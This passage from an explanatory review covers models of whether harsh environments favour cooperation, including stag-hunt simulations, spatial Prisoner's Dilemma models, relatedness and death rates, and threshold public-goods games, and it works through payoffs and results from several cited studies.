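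Salagnac and Wakeley (2021), in *The consequences of switching strategies in a two-player iterated survival game*, studied such late defection when each step is a Prisoner's Dilemma. They found that the incentives depend on the number of defections at the end, not on the length of the game, as in the example at q = 1. Cooperation generally persisted when a lone animal had a poor chance of surviving.

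### Hunting stags when living costs rise

A Prisoner's Dilemma may exaggerate the temptation to exploit a partner. Ibbotson, Jimenez-Romero and Page (2021), in *Dying to cooperate*, think much human cooperation is closer to a Stag Hunt, in which catching a stag takes two hunters and catching a hare takes one. A share of a stag is worth more than a hare, so nobody gains by deserting a partner who is hunting stags. The risk is having a partner who only wants hares. Ibbotson and colleagues made the environment harsher by raising the energy each hunter burns per unit of time, a survival cost that hunters can meet from stored reserves.

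The simulation had 100 stag hunters and 100 hare hunters wandering over a grid with equal numbers of stags and hares. Each hunter starts with 20 units of energy and can't store more. In the standard version, a hare provides 1 unit and a stag provides 2 to each of its two hunters. At a living cost of 0.02 units per time step, a hunter can last 1,000 steps without food, and at 0.1 only 200. Hunters never change their strategy, and their offspring inherit it. Two stag hunters who meet search together. A stag hunter who meets a hare hunter stays with it, unable to get food, until the hare hunter catches a hare or one of them starves.

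Ibbotson and colleagues averaged 100 runs for each combination of living cost and stag value to estimate the chance that each type of hunter was still present after 50,000 steps. Hare hunting was the better strategy at living costs of 0.02 to 0.06. Between 0.07 and 0.09, stag hunters did better as stags became more valuable, and at 0.1 only stag hunters could survive.

Stag hunters eat bigger meals than hare hunters, so they can bear a higher living cost. Ibbotson and colleagues argue that stag hunters lose when life is easy because hare hunters thrive and waste their time. When living costs rise, hare hunters starve and stag hunters find each other more often. A high survival cost thus helps cooperators here by removing individualists, whereas in Smirnov's model it helps by removing exploited cooperators.

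A simplified mathematical version, in which harshness meant catching food more slowly relative to energy loss, also favoured stag hunters in harsher conditions. But the result was very sensitive to how much longer a stag kept its hunters well fed than a hare did. If the difference was too small, hare hunters always won. Stag hunters also reappeared in sufficiently mild environments, so even here cooperation did not always increase with harshness.

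Communication removed most of the stag hunters' disadvantage in a second set of simulations, where a stag hunter could ask a potential partner what it was hunting and walk away if the answer was hares. Neither type had an overall advantage at living costs up to 0.06, and stag hunters dominated above that. They could survive even at 0.12, the highest cost that Ibbotson and colleagues tried. Stag hunters had no clear lead at low living costs because asking still took time and energy. The benefit also depends on honest answers. A hare hunter has little reason to lie, but a defector in a Prisoner's Dilemma has good reason to promise cooperation falsely.

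### What hungry players chose

To see whether people adjust their choices to hardship, Ibbotson and colleagues turned the simulation into an online game for 132 unpaid volunteers, all undergraduates in psychology or childhood studies at a British university. Each player steered one hunter through several games with different living costs, trying to keep it alive. A bar showed the hunter's energy, and players could switch between hares and stags at any time.

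The researchers analysed 3,098 decisions to switch from one prey to the other. The less energy players had left, the more likely a switch was to be from hares to stags. Each extra unit of energy cut the odds that a switch was to stags by about 6% in the games with low living costs and 17% in those with high ones. According to the fitted lines, when reserves were close to zero, 68% of switches were to stags in good times and 91% in hard times. Living costs by themselves had a statistically significant effect, but it explained almost none of the variation.

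One reason may be that a player who has switched to stags must switch back to hares before switching to stags again. The analysis can therefore show how hungry players were when they switched to stags, but not whether they spent more time hunting them in hard times.

It is also doubtful that the players were choosing cooperation as such. The instructions promised 100 calories for catching a hare and a 50% chance of 200 for a stag. Both are worth 100 on average, but choosing the stag also meant taking a gamble. Someone about to starve may need 200 calories and take the gamble even without a partner. Ibbotson and colleagues compare their players to hungry sparrows, salmon and slime moulds, which take more risks when food runs low. A test of cooperation would need a solitary gamble with the same odds, or a shared hunt with a certain reward.

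### Sharing as insurance

Cooperation can also make an animal's food supply steadier, and Andras and colleagues argue that this is why cooperation flourishes in harsh places. In their argument, a harsher environment has the same food, but cold or predators, for example, make it harder to obtain. Small items are then no longer worth the effort, and the animal's usable food supply becomes less predictable.

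Suppose an animal finds items worth 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units with equal probability. Its average find is 6, with a variance of 8. If conditions worsen until items below 6 are not worth collecting, those finds count as zero. The average drops to 4.8 and the variance rises to about 17. Andras and colleagues proved that the variance always rises as long as more than half of all finds remain worth taking. When fewer remain, it can fall. The variance would be about 20 if only the 8s and 10s were worth collecting, but 16 if only the 10s were.

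Andras and colleagues then used a simulation to test whether unpredictability increases cooperation. About 1,500 agents moved around a plane and played a Prisoner's Dilemma-type game with one of their ten nearest neighbours at a time. Agents died if they could not meet their living requirements. The others left offspring in proportion to their resources, and the offspring inherited their parent's tendency to cooperate, with small changes. The researchers ran 20 populations at each of three levels of random variation in income. The surviving populations cooperated more when income varied more.

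They explain cooperation as a form of insurance. Suppose two animals each find either 10 units of food or nothing, with equal probability, and need more than 4 to survive. Alone, each has a 50% chance. If they share equally, both survive unless neither finds anything, which raises the chance to 75%. An animal that finds food can give away half and still survive, and doing so may save a useful partner. But if each needs more than 6, sharing when only one finds food kills both, including the one that would have survived alone, and the chance of survival falls to 25%. Sharing protects against bad luck, but not when the average income is too low to live on, and then the gamble that Ibbotson's hungry players took makes more sense.

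Andras and colleagues suggest insurance as a likely explanation for their result but do not prove it mathematically. In their simulation, cooperation changes an agent's expected income but not the size of the random variation around it, so the agents may have been safer because they were richer, not because they pooled their risk. Greater uncertainty also meant that two agents more often had no joint gain to divide, in which case cheating a cooperator brought nothing extra. Because offspring began life close to their parent, cooperators often had relatives as neighbours, which Andras and colleagues accept may have contributed to the result.

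## The view that harsh conditions favour cooperation by thinning and clustering the population

In Smirnov's model, a defector whose victim dies has nobody left to exploit, but in most real populations the defector could look for another victim. Smaldino, Schank and McElreath allowed for this by letting agents move around a grid, reproduce and die. They found that a higher survival cost, q, hurts cooperators at first but increases their share of the population in the long run. Harshness in their model changes how many neighbours an individual has and who they are, as well as what the individual earns.

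### Early losses and later gains

Van Gelderen and Yorke-Smith reran this model in *Variability of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, placing 500 agents at random on a grid of 50 by 50 cells with edges that wrap around. Half of the agents always cooperate and half always defect. At each time step, an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with an agent in one of the eight neighbouring cells, or tries to move if it finds no partner. Two cooperators gain 3 units of energy each, and two defectors gain nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector gains 5 units and the cooperator loses between 0.25 and 2.5. Every agent then loses q units, and those that run out of energy die. An agent with 100 units can give 50 to an offspring with the same strategy if a neighbouring cell is empty.

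Suppose an agent loses 1 unit each time it gives help that isn't returned. At q = 0, a newborn agent with 50 units and a steady supply of cooperating partners can reproduce after 17 steps if it cooperates and 10 if it defects. At q = 1.5 these times rise to 34 and 15 steps, so the defector's lead grows from 7 steps to 19. A cooperator that meets only defectors dies after 20 steps at q = 1.5, compared with 50 at q = 0. Where the two types mix, a harsher environment therefore increases the advantage of defecting.

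A defector surrounded by other defectors could live forever at q = 0, but now it starves after 34 steps. Defectors die once they have no cooperators left to exploit, and groups of cooperators can spread into the empty cells. Smaldino, Newson and colleagues (2013) report in *Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family* that the fittest individuals in the original model lived in groups with many cooperators. Local populations died out where cooperators were scarce or poorly clustered.

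Van Gelderen and Yorke-Smith ran the model 120 times at each of four survival costs, for up to 100,000 steps:

| Survival cost q | Net gain per step, two cooperators | Net gain per step, two defectors | Runs where defectors drove out cooperators | Runs where the population collapsed | Runs where both types persisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 7 | 113 |
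| 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 2.25 | 0.75 | −2.25 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

Cooperators were safest at a moderate survival cost. At q = 2.25, a cooperator has to find a cooperating partner in at least three steps out of four to break even, which is difficult when half the agents defect. In some of the collapses at lower costs, a few surviving cooperators might have recovered if the run had continued. Van Gelderen and Yorke-Smith stopped a run as soon as one strategy vanished and called it a collapse if fewer than 250 agents were left.

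The payoffs explain much of this pattern. Two defectors earn nothing together, so any survival cost above zero eventually kills a population of defectors. If they earned 1 each, they could survive a cost of 0.75 as long as they found partners often enough, and a mild increase in harshness wouldn't remove them.

Empty space alone did not protect cooperators. In half of the runs, van Gelderen and Yorke-Smith limited the population to 1,250 agents, so at least half of the grid was always empty. With no survival cost and a cost of 1 or more for unreciprocated help, defectors drove out cooperators in all 45 runs with this limit but in only 5 of 45 without it. Thinning the population seems to help only if it removes defectors that have run out of cooperators to exploit.

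Raising the cost of unreciprocated help from 0.25 to 2.5 also did not have the same effect as raising the survival cost. The number of runs that ended in extinction rose from 0 to 19 out of 30 at q = 0, and from 3 to 8 out of 30 at q = 1.5.

Even when cooperators and defectors both survive, they may not settle into a steady balance. Smaldino, Schank and McElreath described bursts in which cooperators spread until defectors exploited the new cooperators and then died off themselves. They attributed these bursts partly to changes in population size, but van Gelderen and Yorke-Smith saw many large swings in the share of cooperators while population size stayed about the same. Smaldino (2013), in *Cooperation in harsh environments and the emergence of spatial patterns*, found a critical survival cost for each set of payoffs. Clusters of cooperators grew slowly below this cost because defectors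 hindered them, while above it cooperators spread quickly but defectors could then break into their clusters.

### The survival cost that cooperators can bear

Stored energy gives an agent in these simulations time to find a better neighbourhood. Szolnoki, Antonioni and colleagues (2014), in *Binary birth-death dynamics and the expansion of cooperation*, used a model without stored energy. Their individuals stay in one place and play with their four nearest neighbours. An individual whose total payoff reaches a threshold q survives and puts an offspring on a nearby empty site, if there is one. An individual that falls short dies. Earning more than q brings no advantage, so a defector with a payoff far above q reproduces no faster than a cooperator that just reaches it.

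Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0. If a defector gains 1.5 from a cooperator and the cooperator loses 0.2, then at q = 1.5 a defector needs only one cooperating neighbour to survive, while a cooperator needs two. At q = 2, the defector also needs two. A cooperator can still survive with two if its other neighbouring sites are empty, but needs three if it has a defecting neighbour. A higher q therefore makes defectors depend on more cooperating neighbours, which are hard to keep because defectors crowd cooperators out.

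Szolnoki and colleagues found three outcomes, depending on q. When q was very low, cooperators and defectors could both survive, and they spread more or less at random. At intermediate values cooperators did best, and at q = 2 they dominated throughout the Prisoner's Dilemma. When q was too high for anyone to reach, everyone died. A cooperator earns at most 4, when all four of its neighbours cooperate, so it cannot survive if q is above 4.

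Empty space mattered a great deal here, unlike in van Gelderen and Yorke-Smith's runs with no survival cost. At q = 1.5, defectors held cooperators back on a grid populated throughout. When Szolnoki and colleagues populated only a patch in the middle, some cooperators broke away and expanded without limit. Defectors could not follow, because they can't live in empty territory without cooperators to exploit.

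The advantage was more fragile when each individual played with 40 others instead of four. In the harshest example, q was 29, a defector gained 2 from each cooperator and a cooperator lost 1 to each defector. A defector needed 15 cooperators within range to survive, and a cooperator with 40 neighbours could tolerate at most five defectors. On a fully populated grid, defectors wiped out the cooperators and then died themselves. With empty space around them, some cooperators escaped, but a belt of defectors followed them along part of their border. The cooperators' survival depended on the shape of that border, because defectors could close in on them if it curved around them.

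An intermediate q also favoured cooperation in an earlier cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule. In the basic version, from Alonso, Fernández and Fort's *Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata revisited*, nobody dies. Each player copies its most successful neighbour if that neighbour's score reaches q. Otherwise, the player has a 10% chance of doing the opposite of what that neighbour does.

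With eight neighbours, a payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation and 0.5 for mutual defection, everyone defected until the minimum payoff, q, exceeded 4, the most a defector can earn among other defectors. Cooperation then rose in steps, because a defector needed more cooperating neighbours to exceed a higher q. If defectors gained only slightly more than 1 from a cooperator, cooperation peaked when q was between 6 and 8, where a defector needed at least four cooperating neighbours. At q = 8, cooperation dropped abruptly, because even a cooperator surrounded by cooperators could no longer exceed the minimum.

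Part of this result comes from the copying rule. Defectors that fail turn their neighbours into cooperators one time in ten, so cooperation can restart wherever defection stops being advantageous. For the same reason, about 10% of players still cooperated when q was too high for anyone to reach, even though the environment did not reward cooperation. Alonso and colleagues found that cooperation depended on q in much the same way in a version where players could die and leave empty cells. The peak at an intermediate value of q therefore doesn't require a thinner population, but it does require neighbours who differ from place to place.

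### What a higher death rate does to relatedness

Deaths can also favour cooperation when they do not depend on an individual's payoff. Zhang and Hui (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, made the environment harsher by raising the death rate equally for cooperators and defectors. In their model, each site in the habitat is empty or holds one individual. Payoffs add to the birth rate, and offspring settle on empty sites anywhere in the habitat.

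Let a be the amount of assortment and n the fraction of sites that are occupied. With probability a, an individual meets another of its own type. Otherwise, it tries a random site and finds a partner there with probability n. A cooperator pays the cost of helping whenever it has a partner, which happens with probability a + (1 − a)n. But it receives more help than a defector only through the assorted encounters, which have probability a. Cooperators therefore increase when

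a × benefit > [a + (1 − a)n] × cost.

Dividing by the term in square brackets gives Hamilton's rule, by which helping spreads if the benefit multiplied by relatedness exceeds the cost. Relatedness here measures how much likelier a cooperator's partner is to cooperate than a defector's, and equals

a / [a + (1 − a)n].

Suppose assortment is 0.1. In a full habitat, relatedness is also 0.1, so cooperators can invade only if the benefit is more than ten times the cost. If the death rate is half of the defectors' birth rate, defectors fill half of the habitat and the benefit need only exceed 5.5 times the cost. If the death rate is 90% of the birth rate, defectors fill a tenth of the habitat and the threshold falls to 1.9 times the cost. In a thinner population, a cooperator helps fewer random partners without return but has just as many assorted encounters.

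This depends on cooperators losing nothing when they are alone. Zhang and Hui point out that cooperation does less well if help is wasted on empty sites, as it might be for bacteria that release a useful substance into their surroundings.

At a high enough death rate, cooperators can sustain a population where defectors can't, because their help adds to each other's birth rates. Cooperators may therefore be the first to settle a harsh habitat. If the death rate is somewhat higher, they succeed only if enough of them arrive together, and if it is higher still, they die out too. After cooperators have filled part of the habitat, defectors may invade. The two types can then coexist, rise and fall in cycles, or die out together. *On the dynamic persistence of cooperation* (2000) had already described this sequence for separate sites, with each site's life cycle starting from a single cooperator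 and ending after defectors take over.

Similar cycles appear when the environment responds to the population. In *Three-state coevolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedback* (2025), tight clusters of cooperators form in a barren habitat and restore it, after which defectors invade and ruin it again. Empty sites can also act as a barrier between cooperators and defectors. *Effects of spatial environmental noise on evolution of cooperation* (2026) builds on an earlier finding by Park and colleagues that gaps in a growing one-dimensional habitat separate the two, so cooperators survive in harsh conditions where defectors die out.

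Thinning can create assortment by chance. If half of a population cooperates and each new group has two founders drawn at random, half of the groups will contain only one type, whereas with 20 founders almost every group will be mixed. Waite, Cannistra and Shou (2015) argue in *Defectors Can Create Conditions That Rescue Cooperation* that the population collapse defectors cause can rescue cooperation in this way, by leaving small local groups that differ widely in their share of cooperators.

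### Whether assortment does all the work

One objection is that harsh conditions help cooperators only by bringing them together. If so, anything else that kept cooperators together would help them as much, and a harsh environment where individuals mixed freely would have no more cooperation than a mild one.

The payoffs in the 2013 model support this objection. If partners meet at random and a fraction x of them cooperate, a defector earns 5x on average, while a cooperator earns 3x minus its losses to defectors, which is always less. The model subtracts the same survival cost q from both, so raising q cannot change which earns more. Without clusters, a higher q would kill cooperators sooner than defectors.

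Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016) tested the objection by mixing a population. In their paper, *High cost enhances cooperation through the interplay between evolution and self-organisation*, "harsh" means that individuals give up more when they help, rather than that survival is harder.

Individuals on a grid produce a public good that they share equally with their eight neighbouring sites, and they can't reproduce without enough of it. Each unit produced yields a total benefit of 10, of which the producer gets about 1.1.

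Production was high when a unit cost up to 1.5, fell to the minimum needed for survival at costs between 2 and 3, and rose again above 3. At these higher costs, the population split into cooperators and selfish individuals that produced almost nothing. The selfish individuals invaded the cooperators faster as costs rose, then died and left empty space behind them. Cooperators that produced more spread into this space faster, so selection at its edge favoured greater production. When Colizzi and Hogeweg mixed the population and destroyed these spatial patterns, only selfish individuals prospered, and the whole population eventually died out.

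In Zhang and Hui's formula, if the degree of assortment, a, is zero, relatedness is zero at every density, and no death rate can help cooperators invade. When there is some assortment, a higher death rate makes it more effective. Harshness and assortment multiply each other's effects in this model, so neither alone accounts for cooperators' success.

In the family model by Smaldino and colleagues, family life provides the assortment, so harshness does not have to create it. Harsher environments are those where children take more effort to raise. Young adults become helpers with a probability equal to the share of helpers in the family group they grew up in, and families with more helpers can raise more children. Helping became more common as conditions got harsher, although variation between years could let groups survive with fewer helpers.

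Only a model with no assortment can fully answer the objection. Requejo and Camacho (2013) used one in *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents*, where individuals meet at random, remember nothing and cannot recognise each other. The population also stays the same size, so scarcity doesn't thin it. In the model, a harsher environment means that each individual receives fewer resources.

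Each individual holds either one unit of resources or none. An individual that has a unit and receives another divides into two. Defectors that hold a unit attack others at random and steal their resources, but they may lose their own unit in each attack. Cooperators never attack. Both types are equally likely to die, and deaths balance births.

Whether cooperators survive depends on the ratio of the attack rate to the supply of resources. When an attacker had a 50% chance of losing its unit in an attack, cooperators died out if this ratio was below 7.58. Above that value, they survived in a stable mixture with defectors, and their share grew as resources became scarcer. The critical ratio is roughly 1 divided by the cube of the chance of losing the unit. If that chance is only 20%, the attack rate must be about 125 times the supply of resources for cooperators to survive.

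Scarcity protects cooperators in this model because a defector must have a resource unit of its own before it can attack. When resources are scarce, few defectors have one, so cooperators suffer fewer attacks. The average reward from attacking a cooperator stays the same.

Requejo and Camacho therefore answer the objection only for a modest kind of cooperation, in which cooperators refrain from stealing but never sacrifice their own resources to help anyone. Their model does not show that scarcity could sustain such sacrifices among strangers who meet at random.

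*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) also tested restraint from theft, using a simulation that started with 16,384 random strings of computer code. The strings could evolve into programs that copied themselves over their partners. Running each instruction used energy, and a program that stole energy received only 80% of what its partner lost. Theft remained limited even when programs met at random.

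Wasted energy alone did not explain this. In a simpler model where mutual defection drained energy, defectors still took over when reproduction depended on energy after an encounter. Cooperators took over when it depended on energy before the encounter, because defectors could not then use what they had just stolen to reproduce. The main tests of theft kept the energy supply fixed, so they do not show that greater scarcity reduces theft.

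Location mattered more when Jha and colleagues gave some programs more energy than others. Populations with random pairing remained simple and low in energy. When programs interacted only with their neighbours, efficient programs developed in the richer areas and later spread into the poorer ones.

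## The view that a harder target can help or hinder

Clustering and thinning help cooperators by changing whom they meet. Neither effect can occur in De Jaegher's 2020 model, where groups form at random in a very large population and the environment gets harsher only through a higher group target, M. Raising the target makes cooperation less likely, but only up to a point. De Jaegher found that when contributing is costly, cooperation can persist at low targets and at high ones, but not at those in between.

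### Why intermediate targets are the hardest

In De Jaegher's game, each member of a group that reaches its target receives a benefit of 1, and contributing costs a fraction of that. Cooperators spread wherever the pivot probability, Γ(x), exceeds the cost. In the collective-risk dilemma, they spread wherever Γ(x) exceeds c/r, so the two conditions are the same if the cost in De Jaegher's game is set to c/r. For example, paying 17.5% of an endowment to avert a 50% risk corresponds to a cost of 0.35.

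Cooperation can persist only if the peak of Γ is higher than this cost. The height of the peak is

C(N − 1, M − 1) × (M − 1)^(M−1) × (N − M)^(N−M) / (N − 1)^(N−1),

where 0⁰ counts as 1. As M rises from 1 to N, the peak first falls and then rises again. A player is most likely to be pivotal when groups vary little. If all seven members must contribute, the best case for a contributor is a population where everyone else contributes, and the player is then certain to be pivotal. If four must contribute, the best case is a population where half do. The six other members then include exactly three contributors only 20 times in 64, and otherwise there are too many or too few.

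The table shows what follows for groups of seven with b = 10, c = 0.175 and r = 0.5, so that c/r is 0.35:

| Target M | Peak pivot probability | Type of game | Stable share of cooperators | Groups that reach the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Volunteer's Dilemma | 0.16 | 71% | 8.25 |
| 2 | 0.402 | Hybrid | 0.26 | 57% | 7.40 |
| 3 | 0.329 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 0% | 5.00 |
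| 4 | 0.3125 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 0% | 5.00 |
| 5 | 0.329 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 0% | 5.00 |
| 6 | 0.402 | Hybrid | 0.90 | 86% | 7.70 |
| 7 | 1 | Stag Hunt | 1 | 100% | 8.25 |

In a Volunteer's Dilemma, one contributor is enough, and each player would prefer that someone else contribute. Defection can't take over completely, because a player whose fellow members all defect gains by contributing. In a Stag Hunt, the group needs every member to contribute. Nobody gains by free riding, but a player who contributes when others don't wastes the contribution, so universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable.

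In the hybrid game, cooperation spreads only once enough players contribute, as in a Stag Hunt, and then settles at a stable mix of contributors and defectors, as in a Volunteer's Dilemma. Santos and Pacheco found the same pattern. At targets of three to five, contributing loses money on average whatever share of players contributes, and only universal defection is stable. De Jaegher calls this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

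That name is a little misleading. Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*, sort such games by greed, the incentive to defect when others cooperate, and fear, the disincentive to cooperate when others defect. The Volunteer's Dilemma has only greed, the Stag Hunt only fear and the Prisoner's Dilemma both. Under their strict definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is never worse than cooperating, whatever the others do. But at a target of four, a player who knew that exactly three others were contributing would gain 3.25 by joining them, so the game fits only their generalised definition, which is based on average incentives. Groups whose members could see each other's choices might therefore succeed at targets where De Jaegher's players fail.

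### How far the result reaches

Whether cooperation can persist at intermediate targets depends on the ratio of cost to risk, c/r. In groups of seven, cooperation can persist only at targets of one and seven if c/r is above 0.402, and at every target if c/r is below 0.3125. In the example, raising the risk from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers c/r to 0.29, so cooperation can persist at every target. Raising the target from M to M + 1 makes a player more likely to be pivotal only if more than M/N of the population already cooperates.

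When each contribution is small, whether a higher target increases cooperation depends on how cooperation is measured. At c/r = 0.1, the stable share of cooperators in groups of seven rises from 32% at a target of one to 78% at four and 100% at seven. But the share of starting populations that reach these states, which De Jaegher treats as the probability that cooperation evolves, falls from 100% to 78% and then 32%. Hua and colleagues found the same pattern in a repeated game where players observe their group before deciding, with a higher target raising both the stable share of cooperators and the initial share needed to reach it.

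The recovery at high targets in the table also depends on the population starting above the barrier. With a target of seven, it has to start with more than 84% cooperators, so raising the target from four to seven makes cooperation possible under these conditions but not likely.

When costs are just below the peak, cooperation is possible but fragile. With a target of four and c/r = 0.3, the stable share of cooperators is 56% and the barrier is 44%, so a modest shock can lead to universal defection. A brief rise in costs above the peak would have the same effect, and cooperation would not return when costs fell back. De Jaegher concludes that intermediate targets may in practice prevent cooperation at somewhat lower costs than the formula implies.

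The collective-risk dilemma needs a correction in the other direction, because reading the cost as c/r relies on the standard formula, which overstates what contributors lose in failing groups. Under the verbal rules, cooperation with a target of four and a risk of 0.5 dies out only when the contribution exceeds about 19% of the endowment, rather than 16%, so the example in the table would have no gap. The same gap reappears at a contribution of 22%, where cooperation is possible only at targets of one, two, six and seven. If loss is certain, there is no gap at any cost. The U-shape therefore fits a group facing a moderate risk better than one facing certain loss.

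Larger groups have a wider gap but less cooperation on either side of it. In groups of 51, the peak for a target of 26 is 0.11. At c/r = 0.35, a target of one sustains 2% cooperators, and a target of 51 requires the population to start with about 98% cooperators. De Jaegher therefore expects the effect to be clearest in small groups.

Changing the group's size while holding the target fixed has a different effect from changing the target. At c/r = 0.35, a target of four is too hard for seven players but not for five, because the peak rises from 0.31 to 0.42. In groups of 20, the peak is only 0.24, even though four is a small share of the group. A single contributor is still not enough to meet the target, however large the group, so the game can't turn into a Volunteer's Dilemma. The lower peak in larger groups agrees with the economist Mancur Olson's conjecture that larger groups find it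 harder to cooperate.

De Jaegher also predicts how common each game should be. If every target and every cost between 0 and 1 were equally likely, groups of four would face a Volunteer's Dilemma 25% of the time, a Stag Hunt 25%, a hybrid game 22% and a Prisoner's Dilemma 28%. Cooperation by a few members or by nearly all of them should then be more common than cooperation by about half. Sentinel duty, where one lookout may be enough, and cooperative hunting seem to fit this prediction. But nobody has surveyed such cases systematically, some hunting groups include free riders, and there is no obvious reason why all targets and costs would be equally likely in nature.

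### When one player's effort depends on another's

In De Jaegher's earlier models, which have no fixed target, a harsher environment means either that attacks are more frequent or that players' efforts complement each other more, so that one player's effort is worth little without the other's. De Jaegher and Hoyer's *Cooperation and the common enemy effect* gives the simplest version. The value of a shared defence against a natural threat is the sum of everyone's efforts, and players free ride. When the threat is an enemy, the value equals the smallest effort, as if the enemy always struck the weakest point. A player who does less than the others then lowers everyone's protection, including their own, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt.

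De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *By-product mutualism and the ambiguous effects of harsher environments*, vary the degree of complementarity, k, between two players' contributions. In the version De Jaegher restated in 2019, k runs from 0.5 to 1, and each player gets V if both contribute, (1 − k)V if only one does, and nothing if neither does. The first contributor adds (1 − k)V to each player's payoff, and the second adds kV. With V = 10, each contributor adds 5 when k is 0.5, but the first adds 1 and the second adds 9 when k is 0.9.

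Adversity strengthens the boomerang effect, but it also makes contributing alone less worthwhile, which De Jaegher and Hoyer call the sucker effect. How much a player gives up by contributing determines which effect matters.

If contributing costs 6, neither player contributes when k is 0.5. When k is 0.7, the second contributor adds 7, so mutual cooperation is stable, but so is mutual defection. If the cost is 4, both players contribute when k is 0.5, whatever the other does. When k is 0.7, a lone contributor adds only 3, so mutual defection becomes stable as well. Greater adversity thus makes cooperation possible at the higher cost but puts it at risk at the lower one. As k rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the share of cooperators needed for cooperation to get started falls from 75% to 62.5% if the cost is 6, but rises from 25% to 37.5% if the cost is 4.

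In the other version of the model, two animals each guard one side of a territory, and a number of attacks hit the two sides at random. An animal that doesn't guard does no harm if its side escapes attack, so slacking is fairly safe when attacks are rare. With V = 10 and k = 0.75, the payoffs give these results:

| Number of attacks | Value added by the first defender | Value added by the second defender | Outcome if defending costs 3 | Outcome if defending costs 5 |
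|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 | Both defend | Neither defends |
| 2 | 3.13 | 5.63 | Both defend | Both or neither |
| 3 | 2.81 | 6.56 | Both or neither | Both or neither |
| 7 | 2.52 | 7.44 | Both or neither | Both or neither |

In the end, both animals always defend if defending costs less than 2.5 and never defend if it costs more than 7.5, regardless of the number of attacks.

The sucker effect disappears when the two defences complement each other only weakly. At k = 0.5, each defender adds 2.5 with one attack and nearly 5 with many, so more attacks can only encourage defence. With these payoffs, more attacks start to reduce the value a first defender adds once k exceeds two thirds.

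With more than two players, complementarity can have a more complicated effect. De Jaegher (2017), in *Harsh environments and the evolution of multi-player cooperation*, found that greater adversity had opposite effects at low and high costs, as in pairs. At intermediate costs, however, cooperation became more likely as adversity rose and then less likely. This is the reverse of the U-shape for targets, even though the two models have the same games at their extremes. At the lowest degree of complementarity the first contributor provides everything, and at the highest everyone is needed. In between, each contributor adds something, whereas with an intermediate target one pivotal contribution still determines whether the benefit is provided at all.

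### Unequal partners

These results all assume that the partners are alike. De Jaegher found that large enough differences between them reverse the pattern. Suppose a strong player receives 80% of whatever the pair produces. With V = 10, the strong player gains 8 from contributing alone when k is 0.5, but only 4.8 when k is 0.7. The weak player gains 2 from joining in when k is 0.5 and 2.8 when k is 0.7.

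If contributing costs 6, the strong player contributes alone in the milder environment and nobody contributes in the harsher one. If it costs 2.5, the strong player again contributes alone in the milder environment, but both players contribute in the harsher one. Adversity here discourages cooperation when the cost is high and encourages it when the cost is low. It can also have both effects in turn as conditions worsen. At k = 0.9 the strong player gains only 1.6 from contributing alone, so even at a cost of 2.5 the pair may end up contributing nothing.

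Predicting the effect in a real species would therefore require knowing how much an individual loses by contributing, relative to the benefit, which De Jaegher admits is hard to measure. The measures can also change together, since a larger prey animal may make each hunter more important and increase what each one loses by hunting.

### Goods that can be withheld and enemies that adapt

The effect of adversity can depend on who shares the benefit, which may be easier to observe. In *Harsh environments*, De Jaegher (2019) found that adversity consistently discourages cooperation in producing club goods, which only contributors can enjoy, and consistently encourages it for charity goods, which only non-contributors can enjoy. Crowding, where each animal's share depends on how many contribute, did not change either result.

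The pair model suggests why club goods behave this way. If only hunters eat, a hunter whose partner also hunts gets V and would get nothing by staying at home, however harsh the environment. Staying at home cannot become worse, so there is no boomerang effect. A lone hunter still gets only (1 − k)V, which shrinks as k rises, so the sucker effect remains. With a charity good, a rise in k shrinks the amount a defector can take from a lone contributor, so defecting becomes less tempting. That alone wouldn't make contributing worthwhile in a single encounter between unrelated individuals, because a contributor would still be giving something up for a good it never receives.

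This complicates the common-enemy hypothesis, because cooperative hunting is one of its standard examples and animals that stay out of a hunt may get a smaller share of the prey. The more completely hunters can exclude these animals from the prey, the closer the hunt comes to the case where harshness discourages cooperation.

Unlike a cold winter, a predator or rival may change its behaviour in response to the defence. *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies* (De Jaegher, 2017) models two defenders protecting a common resource. When the number of attacks is fixed and complementarity is low, more attacks encourage cooperation. When complementarity is high, more attacks encourage cooperation only if defenders give up a lot to defend, and discourage it if they give up little. When the attacker chooses the number of attacks, the discouraging effect remains, but the encouraging effect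 occurs only at the lowest degrees of complementarity. One possible reason is that an attacker does badly if it attacks so often that its victims unite, so it attacks less often.

An enemy that chooses whom to attack can have the opposite effect. In *Threat of sabotage as a driver of collective action* (De Jaegher, 2022), the adversary's best response is to sabotage whoever makes the smallest effort. Anyone who falls behind then gains a lot from catching up, which can keep all the contributors working hard. When their efforts are sufficiently complementary, they are better off than they would be without the adversary.

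### Why intermediate targets do best on networks

The U-shape seems to be inverted on networks. In *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation*, Szolnoki and Perc (2010) placed players on square and triangular grids and on random networks. Each player belongs to a group centred on itself and to the groups centred on its neighbours. A cooperator contributes 1 to each of these groups, and every member of a group that reaches its target receives a fixed reward. Players tend to copy neighbours who earn more. With a reward of 0.6 times the group size, cooperation was highest at an intermediate target for every group size tested, from 5 to 25.

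Szolnoki and Perc explain this by separating active cooperators, whose group reaches its target, from inactive ones, whose contributions produce no benefit. In groups of 25 with a target of two, nearly all cooperators are active. But they gain little from having more cooperators nearby, so they don't form clusters, and a moderate number of them live among a majority of defectors.

With a target of 22, nearly all cooperators are inactive and die out within about 100 rounds of updating. The few active ones can't spread because too many defectors at the edge of a cluster would have to switch at once, and a single defection inside the cluster can make it fail.

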